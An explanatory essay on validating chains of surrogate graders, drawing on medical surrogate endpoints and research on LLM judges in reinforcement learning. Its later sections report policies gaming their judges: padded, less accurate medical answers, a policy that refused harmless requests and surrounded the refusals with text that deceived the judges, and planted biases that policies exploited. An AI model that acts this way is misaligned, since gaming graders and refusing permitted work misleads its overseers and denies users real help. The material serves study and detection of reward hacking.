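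The worst case gets worse as a chain gets longer, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and the angles of successive links can add up. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 37 degrees, so the angles of three such links can add up to 111 degrees, which is a correlation of −0.35 between the two ends of the chain. A developer who checks a judge against a reference judge, the reference judge against a "judge of judges", and the judge of judges against people needs a correlation above 0.87 at each link to be sure that the first judge correlates positively with people.

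### When correlations multiply

People often multiply the two correlations, which gives 0.64 for two links of 0.8. This is correct only if the partial correlation is zero, meaning that once we know how a change affects the reference judge's score, its effect on the judge's score doesn't help predict physicians' ratings. A judge trained to copy its reference might come close to this if its copying errors are random. It would still repeat the reference's mistakes and add some of its own, and even a perfect copy would correlate with physicians' ratings only as well as the reference does.

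If the two graders make unrelated errors, multiplying the correlations gives too low an estimate. Suppose each grader's effects correlate at 0.8 with physicians' effects. The graders' effects will then correlate at 0.64 with each other, and multiplying 0.64 by 0.8 gives 0.51 for a grader whose true correlation with physicians is 0.8.

The dangerous case is a judge that shares a bias with its reference and has more of it. In the four changes, both graders overrate long answers, but the judge overrates them more. Training against a judge may encourage answers that exploit such a bias, and in some experiments the resulting answers have fooled both graders.

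Anthropic's check of Bloom offers one small test of whether correlations multiply along a chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.1, and Opus correlated at 0.86 with the human labels. The product is 0.73, close to the 0.75 correlation between Sonnet and the labels. The two links alone would have allowed anything from 0.46 to 1. But these are correlations across transcripts, and they don't show that the effects of changes would multiply too.

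The range also assumes that both correlations come from the same set of changes. If a developer measures the first link on training runs and relies on someone else's study of prompt changes for the second, the formula doesn't apply and the two links guarantee nothing about the whole chain. A developer also can't combine a correlation across answers with a correlation across changes.

### Passing the Prentice criterion at each link

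The Prentice criterion doesn't automatically carry through a chain either. As before, let $W$ be the version of the policy, $S$ the judge's score and $Y$ the physicians' rating, and let $Z$ be the reference judge's score. Testing each link separately means checking that

$$f(Z \mid S, W) = f(Z \mid S) \quad\text{and}\quad f(Y \mid Z, W) = f(Y \mid Z).$$

The first means that among answers with the same score from the judge, the reference judge scores the two versions alike. The second means that among answers with the same score from the reference judge, physicians rate the two versions alike. The developer wants to know whether physicians rate the two versions alike among answers with the same score from the *judge*.

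In the following example, each version writes 100 answers. Each grader gives every answer one of two marks, and the versions get each combination of marks equally often.

| Judge | Reference judge | Answers per version | Accepted by physicians, old version | Accepted by physicians, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| High | Low | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | High | 10 | 8 | 10 |
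| Low | Low | 40 | 8 | 10 |

Both links pass, with the same results for the old and new versions. In the first link, the reference judge gives a high mark to 40 of the 50 answers that the judge marked high and to 10 of the 50 that it marked low. In the second, physicians accept 40 of the 50 answers with a high reference mark and 10 of the 50 with a low one. Yet of each version's 50 answers that the judge marked high, physicians accept 34 from the old version and 30 from the new one.

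This could happen if the new version's bad answers tend to sound more confident than its good ones, and the judge gives confident answers higher marks. It matters if the developer shows users only the answers that the judge marks highly. The share of those answers that are acceptable would fall from 68% to 60%, even though both links passed.

The criterion does carry through if the first link passes and, given the reference judge's score, the physicians' rating depends on neither the version nor the judge's score. Then

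$$f(y \mid s, w) = \sum_z f(y \mid z, s, w)\, f(z \mid s, w) = \sum_z f(y \mid z)\, f(z \mid s),$$

and the right-hand side doesn't involve $w$. A slightly weaker condition is also enough, namely that the version tells us nothing more about the rating once we know *both* scores. The example breaks both conditions. Among answers that both graders marked high, physicians accept 32 of 40 from the old version and 30 of 40 from the new one. The test of the second link missed this because it grouped answers only by the reference mark, which let gains and losses cancel.

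Averages are safer than individual answers. If both links pass for a particular change, a developer can convert the judge's scores into expected reference scores, and those into expected ratings, and get the correct average rating for each version. In the example, physicians accept 50 of 100 answers from each version. But this works only if both links hold exactly for that change, and link correlations of 0.71 are a sign that the relation between averages varies a lot from one change to the next.

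Some outputs therefore need all three measurements, but this need not require extra human labels. If physicians have rated 500 answers from each version, the developer can run both graders on the same 1,000 answers, compare the judge with physicians directly, and check whether physicians' ratings still differ between versions among answers with the same pair of scores. To learn whether *effects* carry through the chain, the developer needs all three measurements for several changes.

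### Lesions, relapses and disability

Medical researchers have built statistical models for chains like this. In multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord, the outcome that matters is lasting disability. Doctors can more quickly count *relapses* (periods when symptoms flare up) and new or growing lesions on brain scans. Researchers have studied lesions as a surrogate for relapses, and both as surrogates for disability.

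Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, modelled all three together. For a given trial, let $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ be the treatment's true effects on lesions, relapses and disability. The model is

$$\mu_2 = \lambda_{20} + \lambda_{21}\mu_1 + e_2, \qquad \mu_3 = \lambda_{30} + \lambda_{31}\mu_1 + \lambda_{32}\mu_2 + e_3,$$

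where $e_2$ and $e_3$ vary from trial to trial. In a good chain, the slopes $\lambda_{21}$ and $\lambda_{32}$ are clearly different from zero, the intercepts are zero (no effect on the surrogate means no effect on the outcome), and $e_2$ and $e_3$ are small. The coefficient $\lambda_{31}$ measures whether the effect on lesions helps predict the effect on disability once we know the effect on relapses. Setting it to zero gives a simpler version of the model, in which the correlations multiply.

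Bujkiewicz and colleagues fitted both versions to 13 comparisons of treatments. Three trials supplied two comparisons each, with the same control group in both, so the data provide less evidence than 13 separate trials would. In the simpler version, the link from relapses to disability looked fairly good, with a slope of 0.48 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.88) and a variance of only 0.02 around the line. The link from lesions to relapses was weak, with a slope of 0.30 (interval −0.09 to 0.70) and a variance of 0.15 around the line.

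We can use these estimates to see what an extra link costs. The model uses logarithms of ratios. A drug that halves the relapse rate would be expected to multiply the odds of worsening disability by 0.67, and for 95% of such drugs the figure would be between 0.51 and 0.89, if we treat the estimates as exact. Now suppose that we know only that a drug reduced lesions by 80%. The expected effect on disability is almost the same, but the variation from both links adds up:

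$$0.02 + 0.48^2 \times 0.15 = 0.055.$$

The range widens to between 0.42 and 1.05, so we can no longer rule out that the drug has no effect on disability. A developer who uses the judge to predict the reference judge's ratings, and then uses those to predict physicians' ratings, has to add up the variation in the same way.

The full model estimated $\lambda_{31}$ at 0.00, as it should be in a simple chain, but the interval ran from −0.38 to 0.31. Thirteen comparisons were too few to tell whether the chain assumption was right.

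Bujkiewicz and colleagues also reproduce Prentice tests that Sormani and colleagues ran on patient data. By the usual reading, lesions passed the test as a surrogate for both relapses and disability, and relapses passed as a surrogate for disability. But in each case, 38% to 47% of the treatment effect remained after adjusting for the surrogate. The test of lesions against relapses was the most precise and came closest to failing, with a remaining effect of −0.17 and a standard error of 0.09.

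### What a second surrogate adds

To test whether knowing both surrogates improves predictions, Bujkiewicz and colleagues hid each comparison's effect on disability in turn and predicted it from the rest of the data. Adding lesions to relapses narrowed the prediction intervals by an average of 2% in the full model and 5% in the simpler one. The largest reduction was 10%.

All the observed effects fell inside the prediction intervals, but the intervals were so wide that this was an easy test. The drug significantly reduced disability in six of the 13 comparisons, yet only one of the 13 intervals excluded the possibility of no benefit, and only in the simpler model.

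In simulations with 15 trials each, the gain was similarly small when the effects followed a normal distribution. Wrongly assuming a simple chain did little harm, but all three correlations were 0.8, so the surrogate at the start of the chain predicted the outcome better than multiplying the correlations along the chain would suggest. Bujkiewicz and colleagues did not simulate the dangerous case, in which that surrogate predicts the outcome worse than multiplying would suggest.

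*Combining Correlated Outcomes and Surrogate Endpoints in a Network Meta-Analysis* (Hoang and Kim, 2020) applies the simpler model to 45 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with a chain from tumour response to progression-free survival to overall survival. The trial-level $R^2$ was 0.54 (0.25 to 0.76) with progression-free survival as the only surrogate, and 0.53 when tumour response was added. The strength of a link may also depend on the drug, so *Bivariate network meta-analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* (Bujkiewicz, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that estimates the link from tumour response to progression-free survival separately for each treatment comparison.

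Adding the small judge's scores therefore probably won't help much when a developer already has precise reference scores for a change. They are more likely to help when the reference judge has graded only a small sample. In the multiple sclerosis model, a precise measurement early in the chain can make a noisy one further along more precise.

### A myeloma drug that improved every surrogate

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Treatment has improved so much that survival is now hard to use as an endpoint. Median survival for newly diagnosed patients rose from about 3.5 years in the late 1990s to more than 10 years, according to an FDA briefing document (2024). The agency often bases ordinary approval on progression-free survival, while also looking at overall survival, but even progression now takes years in many patients.

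The FDA traditionally based accelerated approval on the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. New drug combinations now produce a response in about 90% of newly diagnosed patients, which leaves little room to show that the next one is better. Researchers therefore turned to *minimal residual disease* (MRD), the cancer cells that remain in the bone marrow after treatment. Current tests can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones, and doctors call a patient "MRD-negative" if the test finds none. MRD can stand in for progression-free survival, which in turn stands in for survival.

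The BELLINI trial shows how such a chain can fail. It enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or stopped responding after one to three earlier treatments. All of them took two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone. The investigators randomly assigned two thirds of the patients to take venetoclax as well and one third to take a placebo. A safety warning from the FDA (2019) gives the results after a median follow-up of about 18 months:

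| | Venetoclax | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| MRD-negative | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 months | 11.5 months |
| Deaths | 41 of 194 (21.1%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |

Venetoclax improved all three surrogates and nearly doubled progression-free survival. But patients taking it died at about twice the rate of those on placebo (hazard ratio 2.03, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.94). The FDA stopped enrolment in BELLINI on 6 March 2019 and suspended it in other myeloma trials of the drug.

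Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progression, but it still did not show the danger of venetoclax because the drug delayed progression in enough patients to outweigh the extra deaths. A rubric can fail in the same way if it includes a criterion for dangerous advice but gives most of its points to other criteria.

Routine safety figures did not reveal the problem either. Serious adverse events affected 48.2% of patients on venetoclax and 50.0% of those on placebo, and the rates of serious infection were almost equal. Apart from the myeloma itself, the common causes of death on venetoclax were sepsis, pneumonia and cardiac arrest, but the infection rates did not reflect the difference in deaths.

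Later data made the harm look smaller. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025) report the final results in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone*, after a median follow-up of 45.6 months. The hazard ratio for death had fallen to 1.19, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.77, so the trial doesn't prove that venetoclax shortens life overall. The early estimate was based on only 52 deaths and may have exaggerated the harm. But progression-free survival was still about twice as long with venetoclax, 23.4 months against 11.4, with no visible benefit to overall survival. Kumar and colleagues advise against using the drug in the general population of patients with relapsed myeloma.

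The chain may hold for some patients. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps cancer cells alive, and myeloma cells with a rearrangement called t(11;14) tend to depend on it. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* reports that in BELLINI patients with this rearrangement, median progression-free survival was 36.8 months on venetoclax and 9.3 months on placebo. Their hazard ratio for death was 0.61, but the confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 2.32, so the drug could have lengthened or shortened their lives. Most of the deaths were among patients who lacked the rearrangement and whose cells had little BCL-2.

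### The evidence on residual disease

Two research groups asked the FDA to accept residual disease as an endpoint anyway, and the agency analyzed their combined data itself. The association was strong among patients. Those with a complete response and no detectable residual disease had 2.9 to 7.7 times the odds of remaining free of progression past a given time compared with other patients, depending on the type of patient and when doctors tested them. Their odds of surviving past a given time were 2.8 to 6.5 times as high.

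The effects of treatments were another matter. The FDA's trial-level results for residual disease at 12 months were:

| Patients | Comparisons | $R^2$ with progression-free survival (95% interval) | $R^2$ with overall survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, eligible for a transplant | 13 | 0.35 (0 to 0.77) | 0.36 (0 to 0.78) |
| New, not eligible | 7 | 0.83 (0.61 to 1) | 0.34 (0 to 0.91) |
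| Relapsed or resistant | 4 | 0.00 (0 to 0.10) | 0.12 (0 to 0.70) |

The second row resembles a judge that predicts its reference well but people's judgments poorly. In these patients, the effect on residual disease predicted the effect on progression-free survival well, but seven comparisons were too few to show how well it predicted the effect on overall survival. The estimate for overall survival was 0.34 with one statistical method and 0.52 with another. The FDA concluded that no trial-level association with overall survival had been shown in any group.

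A surrogate threshold would not have protected patients in the BELLINI trial. The trial's results for minimal residual disease (MRD) correspond to an odds ratio of about 15, although this depends on a single MRD-negative patient in the placebo group. That is above 12.3, the highest threshold the FDA calculated for predicting a survival benefit. The FDA's threshold came from newly diagnosed patients. For relapsed patients like those in BELLINI, the association between MRD and survival was too weak to calculate a threshold.

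The University of Miami group called the trial-level association between residual disease and progression-free survival strong, but i2TEAMM concluded that residual disease could not replace progression-free survival. i2TEAMM had required an $R^2$ of at least 0.8 by one of two methods and got 0.40 and 0.44 in its main analysis. It suspected that mixing tests of different sensitivity had weakened the association, because the tests in some older trials could not detect fewer than one cancer cell in 10,000. When it kept only trials with the more sensitive tests and pooled different types of patient, the estimates rose to between 0.61 and 0.78. The explanation is plausible, but the group chose these analyses after seeing the data. A developer who replaces the reference judge partway through a series of changes could create the same problem, and can avoid it by regrading the old outputs with the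 new judge.

The case for the endpoint therefore depended on more than the trial-level figures. Residual disease directly measures the cancer that doctors are trying to remove, and patients without it do much better. Doctors can test for it within a year, whereas in a long trial the comparison treatment may be out of date before the results arrive. An early test can also show that a new drug is unlikely to work. Healio's *FDA panel backs residual disease as reasonable surrogate endpoint in myeloma trials* (2024) reports that the FDA's advisory committee voted 12–0 on 12 April 2024 in favour of using residual disease for accelerated approval.

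### Where the FDA stands

In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance that follows the committee's advice. The FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) lets companies use either measure to seek accelerated approval. In the BEST glossary's terms, this makes residual disease a "reasonably likely" surrogate. Companies should usually have the confirmatory trial under way before approval.

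Under the draft, trials without a control group are acceptable, but randomised ones are preferable because they give better evidence about safety. The company can use a single randomised trial to seek accelerated approval based on residual disease, then follow the same patients to measure progression and survival. It should finish enrolling patients before it analyses residual disease, and it should track deaths to assess safety even if the trial isn't designed to show a survival benefit.

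According to the FDA's briefing document, a trial needs fewer patients to show an effect on residual disease than to show one on progression or survival, so early data on deaths will probably be limited. BELLINI had 52 deaths when the FDA issued its warning, and even then the confidence interval for the hazard ratio barely excluded no difference. A trial only large enough to show an effect on the surrogate could easily have missed the increase in deaths.

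The FDA also limits where companies can use the endpoint. It considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment, for conditions that precede myeloma, and for myeloma that has spread outside the bone marrow. The analyses behind the committee's vote included no trials of CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, so the agency doesn't know whether the results apply to them. According to RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*, some commenters asked for more examples and for the draft to cover other blood cancers.

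A developer with a strong link from judge to reference judge but an uncertain one from reference judge to people could similarly release a change provisionally, based on the two scores. It would keep a random share of users on the old version and compare what happens to the two groups. It would need to decide in advance how many serious harms would make it withdraw the change, start counting those harms on the first day, separately from the average score, and keep enough users on each version to detect a difference.

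## What training against the judge does to the chain

Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a policy to raise the judge's scores. Drug companies also look for compounds that move a marker, as Pfizer did when it developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, but they don't redesign the drug after each blood test in a trial to push the marker higher. In Scale AI's medical experiment, the policy wrote 16 answers to every question on each pass through the training data. The judge therefore produced just over a million scores, and the training algorithm used every batch of them to adjust the policy.

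Training against the judge is the largest difference between AI graders and medical surrogates. A developer measures a judge's accuracy on answers produced before training, which then makes the policy write more of whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge overrates some rare kind of answer, that kind can become common, and the old accuracy figure no longer applies. The nearest medical equivalent is the first phase of CAST, but doctors there chose only once for each patient, from three drugs.

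### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some judge errors do little harm in training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers, many of them on problems with right and wrong answers. They call an error random if its likelihood depends only on how correct the answer is. Random errors multiply the average difference in reward between good and bad answers by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as in Schultzberg's comparison of two versions. The policy therefore usually still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

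One study in the review reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a multiplier of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Other models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the same researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

Errors that depend on something the policy controls are much more dangerous. When experimenters made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because it gave the policy too small an advantage.

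The judge's overall error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much damage training will do. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the medical judge award full marks. The phrase can lower the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a validation set of 500 answers will probably not contain it. In a million training answers, the phrase will appear about 1,000 times, and the algorithm will usually reinforce it.

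A judge can also become less accurate because the policy's mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but 17% after the model writing them got stronger. If half the answers were wrong in both cases, the lower rejection rate alone would raise the pass rate by 25.5 percentage points.

### Visible and hidden failure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the "gold" judge design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimise a policy against a reward model before real quality declines. Collecting human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those. The scores the policies received from the small models kept rising,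 while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

Their gold standard was therefore itself a model. This was a reasonable choice for studying how optimisation exploits an imperfect copy of a known target, because within the experiment the large model's preferences *define* quality. Later researchers have used the same design to study judges for medical answers and creative writing. In those settings the reference judge is only another stand-in for people, so training can go wrong in two ways:

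| | Judge's score | Reference judge's score | Quality for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Visible failure | Rises | Stalls or falls | Probably stalls or falls |
| Hidden failure | Rises | Rises | Falls |

A developer who has only the two model scores can detect a visible failure, but cannot tell a hidden failure from a real improvement.

If the reference judge's scores fall during training while the training judge's scores rise, that is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias in the reference judge, such as always being too strict, would shift all its scores up or down. A fixed bias could not make them fall while the other judge's scores rise. The evidence could still mislead if the reference judge's errors change as the policy's answers change, for example if it becomes unduly harsh as answers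 get longer. Developers should therefore read some of the answers on which the two judges disagree.

### Weak and strong judges on medical questions

Mahmoud and colleagues chose their training judges by comparing several models with the three-model panel on answers from the untrained policy. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. With each judge, they trained one policy on medical questions and another on science questions. These four main runs shared the same training settings.

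They then asked how much of what the policy learned was real. At a fixed sample of 300 questions per subject, they graded a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy, every 25 training steps. For each rubric criterion $k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $U_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ for the criterion's weight, the *exploitation rate* is

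$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

where the sums cover all the questions. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

| | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
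| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the newly credited rubric weight. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative, provided the panel is right when it is unanimous. The rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

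Some of the increase may come from chance rather than from the policy getting better at exploiting the judge. As real improvement slows, chance differences between checkpoints' answers account for more of the new credits, and a lenient judge will get many of those wrong. But other measurements also show that training went on too long. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. When the policy was trained against the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

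The final policy was therefore still well above its starting point on both measures. The more serious problem is that the weak judge's score kept rising, so a developer could not use it to decide when to stop training.

Agreement with human experts before training would not have predicted such different results. Medical experts had labelled about 3,200 combinations of answer and criterion. Against those labels, the weak judge had a macro F1 of 76.3 out of 100, the strong judge 80.2, and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. The two judges were only about four points apart, yet their final exploitation rates differed by a factor of three or four. The panel members reproduced the experts' labels about as well as the strong judge did. The answers in this check came from GPT-4 models, so the figures may not apply to answers from a policy that has trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

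The judges' mistakes followed a few patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT models to sort 53,447 wrong credits and found three kinds in similar proportions:

- The judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion (36.0%). For instance, a criterion might ask for at least three symptoms, and the answer lists only two.
- The judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation (34.6%).
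- The judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim (29.4%).

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of these errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge, although the experiment did not test this.

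### When the judge and the panel share a rubric

When the policy was trained against the strong judge, the judge's score and the panel's score rose together, so the run was a success by the usual standard. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three panel models compare the trained medical policy's answers with the original policy's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these (70%) the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the original policy without it.

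The ratings without the rubric show what had changed. The panel rated each quality from 1 to 7:

| | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and they covered more but also contained more false claims. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to things it should avoid, such as errors. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might be misleading or padded. During training, the policy met 14.9 percentage points more of the criteria about what to include and 2.0 points fewer of those about what to avoid.

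This is Fleming and DeMets's third cause of failure, an effect that the surrogate does not capture. The panel used the same rubric, so it could not detect this effect, however accurately it applied each criterion. To check a rubric, a developer needs graders who have not seen it.

The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the rubrics and training again. The rubric-free graders also had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may have enlarged the difference. These instructions are sensible for medical answers, but physicians might give completeness more weight. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No physicians compared the two policies, so it is unknown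 whether they would have preferred the original.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The researchers showed the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each question. They then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric.

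Let $\ell(o \mid x)$ be the average log-probability per token of answer $o$ to question $x$, and let $\ell(o \mid x, C)$ be the same with rubric $C$ in view. The *self-internalization gap* is the average of

$$\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)$$

over all the answers. It is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. The comparison is useful because even the untrained medical policy wrote good answers by the panel's standard when it could read the rubric, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.25 without it.

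In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, so a developer could have stopped there without running the panel. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across the three policy sizes, stopping at this point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Following the judge's own score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the benefit of using the gap was small in these runs.

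The signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, not anything the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even as graders without the rubric came to prefer the original policy.

Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained each configuration only once. Their confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. And because every measure of quality came from models, the panel may share blind spots with the judges it was checking.

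### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale followed Gao's design more closely in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They made gpt-oss-120b the reference judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train small Qwen3 models as judges, then used those judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

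Some of the small judges gave a score straight away, while others first wrote out their reasoning. Most of the reasoning judges learned in two stages, first by imitating the reference judge's own written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference's. For comparison, two reasoning judges skipped the imitation stage. Agreement with the reference is Krippendorff's alpha, here multiplied by 100:

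| Small judge | Agreement with reference | Reference's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

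By the end of training, the small judges gave almost all the policies close to full marks. A developer choosing by agreement alone would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, which led to a visible failure. The 4B judge trained to imitate the reference agreed with it slightly less than the 8B judge that had no such training, yet the reference gave high scores only to policies trained against the 4B judge. The test used ordinary answers that existed before the policies were trained, so it could not show how each judge would score the unusual answers that training produced.

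Despite these scores, the answers show that reasoning judges did not solve the problem. The policy that started from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary, harmless requests. It surrounded each refusal with text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the answer was, and the reference judge gave these refusals high marks. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers by hand and found the same approach throughout.

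This is the hidden failure in an extreme form. The one hint in the training curve was that the reference's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden jump late in training is a good reason to read some answers, although a real improvement could also be sudden. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions several times to warn about this kind of answer did not help.

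A different judge did not catch it either. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a model compares a policy's answers with a baseline's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The benchmark used different prompts and a different judge from those used in training, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately.

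The deception worked better in some settings than in others. The same policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies that started from two other models did not reach the same level. But a Llama policy trained with a judge that compared pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again with deceptive answers. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have done better, though this is uncertain because models from different companies also share errors.

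Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning makes a small judge much more effective by the reference's standard. A likely explanation is that imitating the reference makes the small judge a closer copy of it, including its weaknesses. When a policy exploits weaknesses that only the small judge has, the reference exposes the failure by marking the answers down. Making the small judge more like the reference can therefore hide failures that the reference would otherwise have caught.

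### A chain that begins with readers' votes

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) builds a chain of judges that starts with Reddit readers' votes on short stories. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of stories written for the same prompt, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on the reference judge's choices and used these smaller judges to train policies that write stories.

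The best-documented small judge, a 4B model that reasons before it answers, agreed with the reference on 83.2% of pairs. By the bounds for an imperfect reference, it could agree with readers' votes on anywhere from about 62% to 96% of pairs. Neither the 83.2% nor this range covers stories written by a policy in training, because readers never voted on those.

At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the judge that answered directly reached a higher peak score from the reference. More training could also make a judge worse to train a policy against. An earlier version of one reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs and a later version on 82.3%, yet the reference scored the policy trained against the earlier version higher.

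This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges trained the policies that the reference scored highest. The difference may come from how closely the judges resembled the reference. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had imitated a reference that also reasoned. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the reference answered directly, and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement alone, as Liu and colleagues' unsuccessful ones did. In both experiments, the judges that worked most like the reference trained the policies it scored highest. Neither experiment isolates this explanation, and Raychev and colleagues raise a version of it only as an untested hypothesis.

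### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a judge's many biases a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced known biases by adding 0.5 to a judge's normal score when an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They could then track the normal score and the bonus separately as they trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and instruction-following tasks.

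The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in the instruction tasks. It tended to start sooner when the odds of the feature over the first 60 steps were higher among successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones. In the instruction tasks, the ratio of these odds was 1.09 for the chosen words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise, and exploitation began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively.

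The pattern comes from only six runs, but it makes sense, because ordinary improvement makes such a feature more common before the bonus has had much influence. It also suggests that static validation is least reliable for the features a policy will exploit soonest. If longer answers are usually better, for example, a judge that rewards length will agree well with people before training, and the policy will quickly learn to write longer answers.

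The normal score in this experiment also came from a model, but one of the follow-up tests, IFBench, uses software to check whether answers obey precise instructions. Training without an added bias raised the policy's IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, which a model judges, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. The software check detected substantial damage that the model judge missed, so a developer should include some tasks with checkable answers even when most of the work is open-ended.

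Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation without knowing which bias is present. With its best underlying model, the agent found the start in all six runs, within about 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed it in three. These results do not measure false alarms, because the policy exploited the judge in all six runs.

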